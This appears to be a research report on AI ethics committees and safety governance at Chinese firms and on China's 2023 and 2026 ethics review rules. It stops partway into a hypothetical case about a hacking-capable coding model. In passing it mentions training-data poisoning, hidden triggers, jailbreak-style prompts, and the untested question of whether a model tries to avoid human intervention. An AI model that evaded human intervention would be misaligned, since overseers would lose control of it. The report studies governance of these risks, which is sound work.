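On 11 November 2021, SenseTime (2021) launched its next ethics report, *AI Ethics for Balanced Development*, alongside a financial technology festival in Singapore. On 10 December, the US Treasury put SenseTime on a list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex" companies. SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* added that nobody could use the document to offer shares to American investors. Caixin Global's *AI Specialist SenseTime Delays Hong Kong IPO After US Blacklisting* (2021) attributes the sanction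 to allegations, which SenseTime denied, that the company's technology helped to repress ethnic minorities.

SenseTime postponed the share sale and relaunched it within weeks. Some investors who had promised in advance to buy shares dropped out. AVCJ's *China’s SenseTime perseveres with IPO despite blacklisting* reports that Chinese state money more than replaced their commitments, raising the total promised from US$450 million to US$511.6 million. A state-backed fund was the largest investor, and two investors under the Shanghai government also took part. SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December.

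### Ethics washing or real review?

The order of events gives some support to both readings.

| Date | Ethics | Sanctions and business |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | | SenseTime sells its majority stake in a security joint venture in Xinjiang |
| July 2019 | Megvii publishes its Core Principles | |
| August 2019 | Megvii describes its ethics committee to investors | Megvii applies to list in Hong Kong |
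| October 2019 | | The US puts Megvii and SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on the Entity List |
| January 2020 | SenseTime sets up its committee; Megvii sets up its governance institute | |
| 2021 | SenseTime builds its product reviews and risk indicators | |
| August 2021 | | SenseTime applies to list in Hong Kong |
| November 2021 | SenseTime launches an ethics report in Singapore | |
| December 2021 | | The US bans investment in both companies; SenseTime lists |
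| 2022 | SenseTime introduces the five risk levels | |
| July 2025 | SenseTime's ethics committee signs a cooperation framework with Indonesia | |

For Megvii, ethics washing is the better explanation. The company published its principles after the Human Rights Watch report and shortly before it applied to list its shares, and it presented the committee to prospective investors. An outside expert denied having joined. Executives may still have believed in the principles, and a company preparing a prospectus has to put many of its internal rules in writing anyway. But the committee has no known decisions that would outweigh the evidence from the timing.

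SenseTime's committee is harder to dismiss as preparation for a stock market listing. It began work 19 months before the company applied to list. SenseTime built the product reviews, the online platform and the indicators in 2021, the year of the listing, so it could have meant them to impress investors or to govern its products. But it added the five risk levels in 2022, after the December 2021 share sale, which suggests that the ethics work was not only for the prospectus. Still, a listed company has to satisfy investors who look at environmental, social and governance ratings, and SenseTime collects awards for its ethics work much as Tencent does.

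SenseTime also uses its ethics committee to build relationships abroad. In 2023 it joined a Singapore government initiative on AI testing, and it says it is one of only two Chinese member companies. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, two SenseTime vice-presidents signed the framework with Indonesia on AI ethics, education and innovation. They were Zhang Wang, who chairs the ethics committee, and Shi Jun, who runs the company's Asia-Pacific business. Ethics advice and sales can legitimately go together, since foreign governments want to know how a supplier controls its products. But the arrangement involves the chair in winning government business that the committee is supposed to be willing to reject.

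Ethics commitments gave the two companies little protection from US government action. The Entity List decision came six weeks after Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong, and the company never listed there. SenseTime already had an ethics committee, a UN reference and two ethics reports when the US Treasury acted against it, and its listing went ahead because Chinese state investors stepped in. If ethics documents helped SenseTime, they probably did so in Southeast Asia and with the Chinese authorities.

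SenseTime sold its stake in the Xinjiang joint venture nine months before its ethics committee existed. The sale is the clearest business decision on the disputed issue, but press coverage and the threat of sanctions are more likely to have caused it than ethics review.

SenseTime responds to the charge of ethics washing partly with an argument about growth. Its doctrine of "balanced development" compares governance to a car's steering wheel and development to its engine. Xu Li, its chief executive, has argued that rules that come too early may hold AI back, while rules that come too late may have disastrous consequences. SenseTime acknowledges in its white paper that business teams may neglect ethics when they see no short-term benefit, so it builds ethics review into the steps that every product already goes through. This should work against carelessness, but it is less likely to work when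 a team and its managers have considered the ethical problem and want the contract regardless.

Arcesati's criticism of Chinese AI companies applies here. They depend on government support, often have the government as a major customer, and sell face recognition and ethnic analysis tools to the police, in stark contrast to their ethical pledges. A committee of four company executives and two outsiders is in a weak position to challenge such a customer. It can still do useful work on a medical scanner or a chatbot, because the state has no interest in those products being unfair or unsafe. It could therefore review most products seriously and leave the disputed police tools alone.

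### Large models and frontier risks

SenseTime now competes in large models as well as face recognition. Its ethics committee's annual report for 2023, a white paper on large-model ethics, used the company's new SenseNova models as its main case. The report called managing the risks of generative AI urgent and urged developers to align models with universal human values. In July 2023 SenseTime launched SenseTrust, a set of tools for checking data, models and finished applications, and warned that more powerful AI had increased the risk of misuse. The company released SenseNova V6 in April 2025.

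The committee's rules now include a regulation on the safety management of large models, with its own review templates. Its "red lines" concern data compliance and content safety, which Chinese regulators test before they let a chatbot go online. Tencent, by contrast, does not specify what its red lines are.

In the 2025 handbook, SenseTime names five difficulties that large models create for ethics governance:

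- Models are becoming harder to explain, and safety measures may reduce performance.
- Misuse can spread on a large scale, especially false or harmful content.
- A model for medicine, finance or the military has to respect professional ethics as well as general values.
- Training data can leak, attackers can poison it, and answers can reveal private information.
- Tests lag behind new risks, such as prompts that trick a model into misbehaving.

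Several of these touch on frontier safety, since a prompt that tricks a model into insulting someone may also trick it into explaining how to make a pathogen. But the handbook does not mention models that help with biological or chemical weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an advanced system. Its general account of AI risks, which covers data, algorithms and applications, is nearly the same as in the 2022 white paper. The long-term dangers in both are unemployment, unfair competition and uncertainty about who is responsible.

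Human control is one of the committee's three founding principles, so its work could easily cover loss of control. SenseTime interprets the principle as a duty on people to keep AI under human control and take responsibility for what it does. Under the handbook, people should be able to intervene effectively in products in specific situations. This is sensible for a driver-assistance system, but it does not include testing whether a model tries to avoid intervention.

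The review procedure also follows products, from a team's proposal through to customers' use. The handbook does not describe a review during training, when a large model can acquire dangerous abilities before anyone has decided which products to build on it. The E3 definition includes effects on public safety, so reviewers could consider weapons or cyberattacks once a product reaches them, but they would need specialists and tests that the handbook does not mention.

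Other parts of SenseTime may do this work. In 2022, a separate working group assessed the security of algorithms, and another committee handled data security and personal information. Different people ran the ethics and algorithm reviews, but the algorithm group used the ethics rating as one factor in classifying a system. SenseTime's engineers also attacked their own models, mainly to see whether an outsider could fool a model, extract information from it or plant a hidden trigger. These tests were meant to protect the models from attack, whereas frontier safety also covers harm that a model could do to people.

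Megvii and SenseTime have both signed the AIIA's safety commitments. SenseTime does not mention the commitments in its ethics chapter for 2024, but reports an award from the AIIA's ethics working group, of which it is a deputy leader.

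## Ethics committees and safety departments at Baidu, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance

Baidu, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance are much larger than Megvii and SenseTime. Baidu runs China's biggest search engine and develops self-driving cars. Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, a cloud business and the Qwen family of AI models. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, runs the payment app Alipay. ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the chatbot Doubao.

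Companies of this size can divide work on AI risk among people who rarely meet. A committee may handle ethics review, while each product team moderates content, an engineering department handles cybersecurity, and the laboratory that trains the models tests them for dangerous abilities. Alibaba publishes enough to show which parts of the company do some of this work, but this is harder to establish for Baidu, Ant Group and ByteDance.

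### Baidu

Robin Li presented Baidu's AI principles on 26 May 2018 at a government data conference in Guizhou, in south-western China. According to a timeline by TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, that was 12 days before Google published its own. Baidu later set out four principles in its ESG report for 2020, which Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025) summarises:

- safety and controllability, which Baidu ranks highest
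- more equal access to technology
- empowerment, meaning that AI should help people learn and grow rather than surpass and replace them
- more freedom and possibilities for humankind

Baidu again called "safe and controllable" the highest principle of AI ethics when it announced its 2022 ESG report. The company thus officially treats safety as the most important part of ethics, but it is less clear what the principle requires. A self-driving car is safe and controllable if it avoids crashes and a passenger can stop it, but a large model might pass any comparable test and still explain how to make a pathogen. The wish that AI should not surpass humans comes closest to frontier safety, though it doesn't specify anything Baidu's engineers could measure.

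#### The Partnership on AI

In October 2018, Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco non-profit that large American technology companies had founded two years earlier to develop and share good practice. The Partnership on AI (2018) announced Baidu as its first Chinese member on 16 October, but its more than 70 members already included an engineering school in Hong Kong, so Baidu was the first from mainland China. Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018) quotes Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, as saying that safety, fairness and transparency should be considered at the start of every project.

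Baidu was joining these companies at an awkward time. The United States and China were in a trade war, partly over technology, and China banned some of the companies, as CNN (2018) pointed out.

Baidu left less than two years later. The news came out on 18 June 2020 in Knight's Wired article *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, but the exact day Baidu left is unclear. Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. It added that it was discussing a renewal and remained "open to other opportunities to collaborate", according to IndiaAI, an Indian government site.

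The financial explanation is hard to accept on its own. A summary of the Wired report, *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, gives an estimated fee of a few hundred thousand dollars a year for companies, whereas Baidu's revenue in 2019 was US$15.4 billion. A fee of US$300,000 would have been about 0.002% of that revenue. The same summary reports that experts attribute the departure mainly to tensions between the United States and China. Companies under pressure do cut small expenses, though, and Baidu may have decided that a politically risky membership was no longer worth even a modest fee.

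Federated Hermes records that in 2020 Baidu reaffirmed its "active participation" in the partnership and described joint work on case studies about fairness and bias. Baidu may have said this before it left, or while it still expected to renew. It is unclear whether the renewal talks produced any result.

The partnership was a forum for discussion, so leaving it probably did not free Baidu from any binding duty. But Baidu lost a regular occasion to explain its practices to other members, including foreign competitors and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch.

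#### The ethics committee

Baidu says it set up a technology ethics committee in October 2023. Federated Hermes dates it to November, perhaps because Baidu announced it with its third-quarter results. The committee is supposed to "guide the practices of technology professionals", according to SCMP's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee*. This is a weaker role than approving products, although the state's 2026 measures now allow such committees to reject projects. It is unclear who chairs Baidu's committee, whether it has any outside members and whether it has ever stopped anything.

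Staff from Federated Hermes, an investment manager, raised ethical concerns in 2019 while attending a self-driving trial at Baidu's headquarters, and asked the company to publish principles for its use of AI. In 2020 Baidu answered a letter from the investor by describing how it blocked harmful content, trained customers to use AI, collected user feedback and reduced bias. Baidu included Li's four principles in its ESG report for that year, but the investor evidently did not consider them enough, because it repeated the request in 2022 and 2023.

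In August 2024, Baidu published its "AI Ethics Measures", which build on the four principles, give the ethics committee an oversight role, and cover training, industry standards and contact with stakeholders. Federated Hermes welcomed the measures but suggested adding "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI whose risks Baidu would consider unacceptable. Such a list could have been a first step towards a safety framework, because Baidu would have had to name the outcomes it was determined to prevent.

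An investor has reason to present its lobbying as effective. The Chinese government also issued general rules on ethics review in 2023, the year Baidu formed its committee, and these are at least as likely as the lobbying to have prompted it. The investor's account is still useful because it shows what Baidu was willing to tell a shareholder in private. Baidu's 2020 reply covered both content moderation and bias, which suggests that someone there could answer questions about both. This may have been an ethics team, a legal department or an investor relations office that collected paragraphs from several others.

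Baidu seems to handle cybersecurity separately from AI ethics. Ranking Digital Rights (2025), a project that compares technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression, cites a 2024 study by the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, which found serious flaws in Chinese keyboard apps, including Baidu's. Poor encryption could expose users' data in transit. Baidu fixed the worst flaws but left some unresolved. Users whose typing leaked would consider this a breach of privacy and therefore an ethical failure, but companies usually treat such flaws as bugs for security engineers to fix. Nothing indicates that Baidu's ethics committee handled them.

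### The Beijing AI Principles

On 28 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the science ministry supports, published the Beijing AI Principles. Unlike Baidu's own principles, they were written for the whole field. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed them, as did Peking and Tsinghua universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. TechNode called the principles the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector. The central government did not issue them, although TechNode thought it very likely that the science ministry had approved them.

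The principles deal separately with research, use and governance. They also acknowledge the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as capable as people across most tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. TechNode considered this more substantial than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had released six days earlier. Like Tencent's ARCC principles, the Beijing principles cover both ordinary ethics and the most extreme risks. Baidu and Alibaba endorsed this combined approach more than five years before Chinese companies signed the AIIA's safety commitments.

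The principles required little of the companies that endorsed them. TechNode complained that, like most others of the time, they contained no concrete steps for carrying them out. It also found them hard to take seriously given how China was already using AI. Its examples included two of the endorsers. Alibaba had brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai that same month, with 1,100 face-recognition cameras, and Baidu was helping to build Xiong'an, a planned new city near Beijing. TechNode still believed that the drafters meant what they wrote. Unlike the drafters, the companies had products to sell, and the principles did not commit them to any particular way of checking those products.

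### Alibaba

Alibaba announced its technology ethics committee in *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an article on its own news site, Alizila. The article is undated but probably comes from September 2022. Cheng Li, then Alibaba's chief technology officer, said he would head the committee. It also included seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, as well as people from Alibaba's legal and compliance teams and its research division, the DAMO Academy.

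The committee's seven outsiders outnumber the two on SenseTime's, but its total membership is unclear, so they may not be able to outvote the insiders. Cheng wanted the committee to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". A chief technology officer understands the products and can make engineers listen, but he is also responsible for getting those products built, so he would have a conflict of interest in a dispute.

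The committee's first task was to design an ethical framework with rules and accountability, covering areas such as algorithms and privacy. Cheng's main example came from Alibaba's shops, where a recommendation algorithm that relies on how often people click on a product and then buy it will favour the products that already sell best. Those products then get more visitors and sales, and small merchants fall further behind. Alibaba's remedies included a section for new products and a model that predicts which new items from small merchants have potential, so that the site can send them visitors. This makes the market fairer and probably also suits Alibaba, which needs new merchants.

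Cheng also mentioned a service that hides Taobao customers' phone numbers from merchants and delivery firms. He described these measures as already in place when Alibaba formed the committee, so they are not examples of the committee's decisions. It is unclear whether the committee has made any decisions public.

The committee's present leadership is also unclear, because Alibaba now has a different chief technology officer, Wu Zeming. The committee still existed in September 2025, when the University of Hong Kong's *Fu Hongyu* (2025) listed Fu as the committee's head researcher. Fu also directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute and has written a report called *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. At the research level, then, one person works on both ethics and *anquan*. He may have more influence on what Alibaba recommends to governments than on what it releases.

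#### Two routes to the board

Alibaba describes its management structure in more detail than the other three companies do, and it places technology ethics mainly under sustainability. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*, which covers the financial year that ended in March 2026, describes a technology ethics working group under the Sustainability Steering Committee. The steering committee's other two working groups deal with supply chains and with diversity. The steering committee consists of managers and reports to the board's Sustainability Committee. The technology ethics working group could be the ethics committee under another name, the committee's support staff, or a separate body.

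Alibaba has a separate reporting line for risk. Its management-level Risk Management Committee identifies the most serious risks to the group and reports every quarter to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, which an independent director chairs. According to Alibaba's *Standardizing Corporate Governance*, the company keeps a list of risks, forms task forces for the major ones and has an emergency procedure. The Risk Management Committee evaluates every business each year, and the results count towards teams' performance assessments.

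Alibaba's *Business integrity* groups technology ethics with cybersecurity, data security and privacy, supplier management and ordinary business ethics, and makes both board committees responsible for overseeing them. Below the board, Alibaba handles these subjects separately. Its ESG report for the 2025 financial year has 131 pages and gives technology ethics a separate two-page chapter, after three pages each on data protection and cybersecurity.

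Alibaba's risk management route would suit frontier safety better than its ethics route. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would be a risk to the whole group, and the Risk Management Committee already has emergency procedures and can report directly to an independent director. It is unclear whether Alibaba's list of risks includes dangerous model capabilities.

#### Checks on Qwen

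Alibaba applies its six ethical principles to its Qwen models. The principles are nearly the same as in Cheng's interview, but the one that was "trustable and accountable" in English is now "trustworthiness and controllability". The difference may only be one of translation.

Alibaba's *Model Governance* bans using Qwen for the sexual exploitation of children, human trafficking, fraud, disinformation, promoting terrorism, and biometric identification without explicit consent. It also bans inferring people's emotions at work or school unless the law permits it. Users must not interfere with critical systems such as power grids or voting machines, and should avoid using Qwen for policing or surveillance "unless explicitly permitted". For a Chinese police force, the state would grant that permission.

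The list does not name biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A general ban on causing harm would cover them, and the rule on terrorism would cover them in some cases. But these rules are for users, and a developer that took frontier safety seriously would also want to know whether its model could help with such weapons.

Alibaba enforces the rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and can suspend accounts. As with Tencent's open models, these measures do not apply to copies that run on other people's computers. The gap is large for Qwen because, according to Alibaba, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of it by mid-2025.

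At a seminar in December 2024, Alibaba vice-president Qian Lei described the company's checks before and after release (Liu, 2024, *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI*). Alibaba screens and labels its training data, adds safety material during training and fully assesses each model before it goes live. After launch, it adds external filters and inspects the results daily. According to another copy of the article, carried by Longport, the pre-launch assessment is meant to ensure the "qualification rate" of generated content across the various risks. This closely resembles the pass rate that the national standard sets for sampled answers.

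Alibaba reports that Qwen models were among the first to receive an enhanced-level certificate under that standard. The certificate is good evidence that Alibaba tests for illegal content and discrimination, but poor evidence on frontier safety, because the standard requires no specific tests for it.

#### The committee with the computing power

In April 2026, Alibaba formed another committee, the AI technology committee, headed by chief executive Eddie Wu. This committee has more obvious power over the company's models. It oversees AI strategy and allocates computing power and staff across the group, Chen reports in *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee*. Wu Zeming convenes it, and Zhou Jingren is its chief AI architect. Zhou also leads the Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, according to Li Jiaying (2026) in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake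 up*.

A body that decides which models get computing power can slow or stop a dangerous model more easily than an ethics committee can. Its reported tasks do not include safety, and it is unclear whether anyone from the ethics committee takes part. If Alibaba's tests for dangerous abilities happen inside the Tongyi Lab, Zhou is responsible both for improving Qwen's abilities and for checking whether they have become dangerous.

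### Ant Group

Much less is known about Ant Group. It is not known when the company formed a technology ethics committee, who chairs it, whether it has outside members or what it has reviewed. The company may still have one, since the 2026 measures require one of any company that develops AI. At a large payment company, such a committee would have many questions to consider, such as whether software treats borrowers fairly.

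*Collaborate to innovate responsibly*, from the group's overseas affiliate Ant International, lists ethics as one of four subjects of the company's compliance training, alongside data privacy, money laundering and changes in regulation. The word "ethics" can mislead here, because the training consists of workshops on integrity and conflicts of interest, and an employee could complete it without learning anything about algorithms. This is the older sense of the word in finance, where compliance officers mainly worry about dishonest staff and customers.

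Alibaba also places technology ethics under "business integrity", together with an examination for all employees on its code of conduct. This is convenient because financial compliance and AI ethics can share trainers, reporting lines and record-keeping. However, reviewing a model takes different skills, and training in either subject would not prepare anyone to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

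### ByteDance

In August 2026, the Chinese business publication 36Kr reported that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and *anquan*. It ranks alongside Douyin and the departments that build the company's models (Seed) and AI products (Flow). The report relies on unnamed people close to the company, and ByteDance did not respond to 36Kr's questions before publication.

Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* translates the unit's name as "data and security", while TechNode translates it as "data and safety". Both articles describe tasks that are almost entirely about data, although the word "safety" might well lead readers to imagine a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour.

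The department grew out of a data team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, one of TikTok's founding staff, set up in 2023. The team first supported ByteDance's overseas products, including TikTok and Dola, the international version of Doubao. It later took charge of buying training data for Seed and checking its quality. ByteDance began merging it with other data teams in early June 2026, and the combined organisation has around 1,000 people. Its work covers each stage in the production of training data:

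- setting standards for data
- finding and buying it
- generating artificial data
- cleaning it
- evaluating its quality

The merger appears to have been driven by commercial competition more than by concern for protecting the public. ByteDance refuses to train its models by distillation, a cheaper method in which one model learns from the answers of another, so it needs more original data. By the beginning of 2026 it had budgeted at least US$10 million for data to train coding models and "world models", which simulate environments. Managers must calculate the return on each data project.

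The head of the department, Wang Yinglei (also known as Adam Wang), has a more relevant background. He used to run platform responsibility at TikTok, which gave him experience of the pressures around harmful content. He also ran live streaming there, which had once been among TikTok's largest sources of revenue. The original data team also included security and compliance staff, who may have checked whether ByteDance could lawfully use the data it bought, though their exact duties are unclear.

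The department could do important safety work even if it tests no models. Because it buys and cleans the data for all of ByteDance's models, it is the obvious place to apply the national standard's limit on illegal and "unhealthy" training data. It could use similar filters to remove detailed information about weapons, as Framework 2.0 recommends. That would be frontier safety work rather than content control, and no report indicates that the department does it.

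No report connects the department with an ethics body. Wang may sit on one, or an ethics committee elsewhere in ByteDance may review the department's purchases, but this is speculation. ByteDance was still deciding the department's structure and staffing in August, so the *anquan* in its name may also refer to duties it has not yet been given.

Seed could equally be responsible for tests of finished models, if ByteDance runs them. Wu Yonghui, who joined Seed from Google to lead its basic research, reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to SCMP's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. He could take a worrying result directly to Liang, but he would be reporting a problem with his own division's product.

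### The four organisation charts

The table lists the body responsible for each of the four kinds of work, as far as company documents and press reports identify it. "Unknown" means that the responsible body is unclear. The company may still do the work without describing it.

| Company | Ethics | Content moderation | Cybersecurity | Frontier testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Technology ethics committee since October 2023; chair and members unknown | Procedures for blocking harmful content; department unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
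| Alibaba | Technology ethics committee, probably since September 2022, with seven outside experts at its launch; current chair unknown. A working group reports to the sustainability managers | Content tests before launch, then automated checks and human review of Qwen; department unknown | Separate from technology ethics, under the same two board committees | Unknown |
| Ant Group | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
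| ByteDance | Unknown; no reported link to the data and *anquan* department | Unknown; the new department's head used to run platform responsibility at TikTok | Unknown | Unknown |

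## The state rules that require AI ethics committees

SenseTime, Alibaba and Baidu formed their ethics committees before national rules requiring them took effect in December 2023. A second set of rules, written specifically for AI, followed in spring 2026. The two sets of rules determine which companies need a committee, who sits on it, what it examines and when the government checks its work.

### From policy to procedure

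In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. In its explanation of the AI measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT describes the *Opinions* as the top-level design for the field.

In September 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies, including the military's science and technology commission, set out the detailed procedure in trial measures for ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*. The measures cover all the sciences, and much of the text is suited to hospitals or biology laboratories, with provisions on consent forms, tissue samples and the treatment of animals. But they list AI with medicine and the life sciences as fields that may need ethics committees, and one review standard covers data and algorithms. Zhou Weijia,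 Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, highlight two innovations: an official list of high-risk projects and a second review of those projects by outside experts.

MIIT and nine other bodies signed the AI measures on 20 March 2026. The measures became public in early April, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They took effect on the day of issue, about two weeks before most companies could read them. The 2023 measures apply to anything the AI measures do not cover.

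### Who needs a committee

The Chinese text of the 2026 measures requires companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals that work on AI to set up an ethics committee in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 measures. That article requires a committee only where research touches "ethically sensitive" areas, and lets other institutions decide for themselves. The rule is therefore probably narrower than Geopolitechs's statement that all companies engaged in AI development must establish ethics committees. Neither set of measures defines "sensitive". A small firm whose software finds scratches on phone screens could reasonably conclude that it needs no committee, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could hardly conclude the same.

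A company without a committee must send any project that may raise ethical risks to a service centre, an outside body that reviews projects for clients. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set up these centres, which need full-time qualified staff. The centres are mainly meant to help small companies, but a large company can also use one if its own committee lacks the expertise to review a project.

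A committee needs at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. SenseTime's 2022 committee had six members, which would have been one too few. The members must include both men and women, people from outside the company and, for AI, experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. The company must provide staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to protect the committee's independence.

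### How a review works

1. The project leader submits an application. It describes the project's purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended products and expected users. It also contains an assessment of the ethical risks, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written promise to respect research ethics.

2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. If they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the project goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should normally finish within 72 hours.

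3. A full meeting needs at least five members, with the required kinds of expertise represented. Outside advisers can speak but cannot vote. Under the 2023 measures, two-thirds of the members present must support a decision, so at a meeting of five it takes four votes.

4. The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. It can take longer over complicated cases. The project leader can appeal within three working days, but the appeal goes to the same committee.

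5. After approval, the committee checks the project again, normally at least every 12 months. The project leader must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the project.

The six review criteria (human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy) are written as questions. Under fairness, for example, the committee asks whether the team chose its training data by reasonable standards. Under controllability, it asks whether the system can withstand extreme conditions and interference. Unlike the CAC's filing tests, the questions have no pass mark, so two committees could both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

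Within 30 days of setting up an ethics committee, a company registers the committee's membership, charter and working rules on the national ethics platform. By 31 March each year, it submits a report on the committee's work in the previous year. The 2023 measures call for reviewers to publish their system and procedures, but do not call for them to publish their decisions.

#### Penalties

The AI measures refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and create no fines of their own. The 2023 measures list these violations: obtaining approval by fraud, starting a project without the necessary approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Committee members can also face penalties, for example for helping a project leader obtain approval dishonestly.

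The list does not mention failing to form a committee, although its final entry covers any other breach of the measures. The company has the first responsibility for investigating violations. If the company or its head is suspected, a higher authority investigates instead. For a private company, that authority is the provincial science department.

### When government experts look again

For three kinds of AI project, the company must obtain an expert re-examination after its own committee has approved the work:

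- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

These three categories date from 2023, when the general list had seven entries. The other four covered subjects such as human embryos and brain implants.

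A private company applies to its provincial authorities for the expert review, while a company owned by the central government applies to the relevant ministry. The authorities appoint at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that conducted the first review. The experts have 30 days to decide whether the committee followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The company's committee then makes the final decision in line with the experts' opinion. Reviewing a listed project can take about 60 days even without extensions. The committee must also check the project again at least every six months.

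The experts work mainly from the company's application and its committee's opinion. They can ask for explanations, but the rules do not require them to test the system. If the company did not look for a dangerous ability, the experts would have to think of it themselves.

The company's committee also decides whether a project belongs on the list. This is a sensible way to sort large numbers of projects, but a lenient committee can keep a project from being reviewed by government experts.

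#### The waiver in Article 26

Article 26 waives the re-examination when registration, filing or approval already covers ethics. Its examples are deepfake-type technology, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. MIIT presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

The 2023 measures had a similar exemption but named only one form of control, administrative approval, which is usually the most demanding. The 2026 text also names registration and filing. It does not specify which filings cover ethics well enough to qualify. The tests for a chatbot's filing cover discrimination, so a developer could argue that the filing qualifies. If the authorities generally accept this argument, few public chatbots will go before a panel of ethics experts, although many can influence public opinion.

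Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The measures do not require this, so if the requirement exists, it comes from the filing rules or from how officials apply them.

### What changed after the draft

MIIT published a draft for comment in August 2025. The final version is largely in line with the draft, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the safety organisation Concordia AI. The table compares CSET's translation of the draft with the final Chinese text.

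| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must form a committee | Institutions with the "necessary prerequisites" | Institutions covered by Article 4 of the 2023 measures |
| Risks to assess in the application | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected applications |
| Data to describe in the application | Types, sources, collection and cleaning | Sources and collection |
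| Review criteria | Five, with no separate criterion for well-being or privacy | Six, including both |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | A centre may not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on scientific progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The draft said that institutions with the means should set up a committee ("有条件的单位应设立"), as quoted in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* by Dai Yibin (2025), a philosopher at Shanghai University. The final text drops this condition but does not make the duty universal. Through its reference to Article 4, it makes the duty depend on how sensitive a company's research is. A start-up with risky research can no longer cite a lack of resources as a reason not to have a committee, though it can presumably still send its projects to a service centre.

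The cuts to the risk assessment matter more for frontier safety. The draft would have required developers to consider what could happen if someone deliberately abused their technology. In the final Chinese text, the assessment covers only "预期应用" (expected applications), and the text does not mention misuse or abuse anywhere.

MIIT's explanation does not give a reason. The drafters may have wanted shorter applications, since they also cut some details about data, or they may have thought that other laws deal with criminals who abuse AI. A committee can still ask about misuse when it weighs a project's risks against its benefits, but the applicant no longer has to raise the subject, and a busy committee will mostly discuss what is in the application.

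### Three hypothetical projects

#### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company is developing a chatbot for lonely adults. The chatbot remembers their conversations and can play a romantic partner. The project could affect users' dignity and health, so it needs an ethics review.

Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, consider human well-being and controllability the most important criteria for emotional AI of this kind. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, they advise companies to examine whether the algorithm could harm users' mental health or manipulate their emotions. A committee might ask how the chatbot responds when a user mentions suicide, and whether heavy users start to withdraw from their friends. It could also object to a feature that discourages people from ending a conversation, even if it is good for business.

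The rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 forbid services from flattering users excessively or inducing emotional dependence. Companies must also intervene when a user's life or health is in danger, and may not offer virtual partners to minors. Part of the ethics committee's job at these companies is to check compliance with these rules.

It is uncertain whether the project needs a re-examination. Duan and colleagues think that a companion robot could fall under the first category, systems that combine humans and machines. A text-only app is harder to classify, but it might fall under the second category if it has a very large audience. The company would then probably rely on the waiver in Article 26. It has to submit a safety assessment for the companion service anyway, and Duan and colleagues expect the waiver to apply if the filing process includes ethics. Even with a waiver,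 the committee would have to check the chatbot every six months.

#### An autonomous system in a chemical plant

Another company wants to sell software that controls a chemical plant. The software can open valves and shut down reactors without an operator's approval. It belongs in the third category because it makes decisions on its own where a mistake could kill people.

The six criteria suit such a project well. The committee would ask whether the software can handle a broken sensor or an unusual mixture of chemicals, whether operators can override it, and who takes over in an emergency. Logs would let investigators reconstruct an accident. The committee could also reject the project if a simpler control system offered nearly the same benefit at less risk.

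The software is neither a public chatbot nor a recommendation algorithm, so Article 26 is unlikely to apply unless another industrial approval already covers the software's ethics. The company would therefore go through both reviews, and a provincial panel would conduct the second.

#### A coding model with strong hacking skills

A third company trains a model to write and repair software. During training, its engineers discover that the model is also very good at finding weaknesses in other people's systems and writing programs to exploit them.

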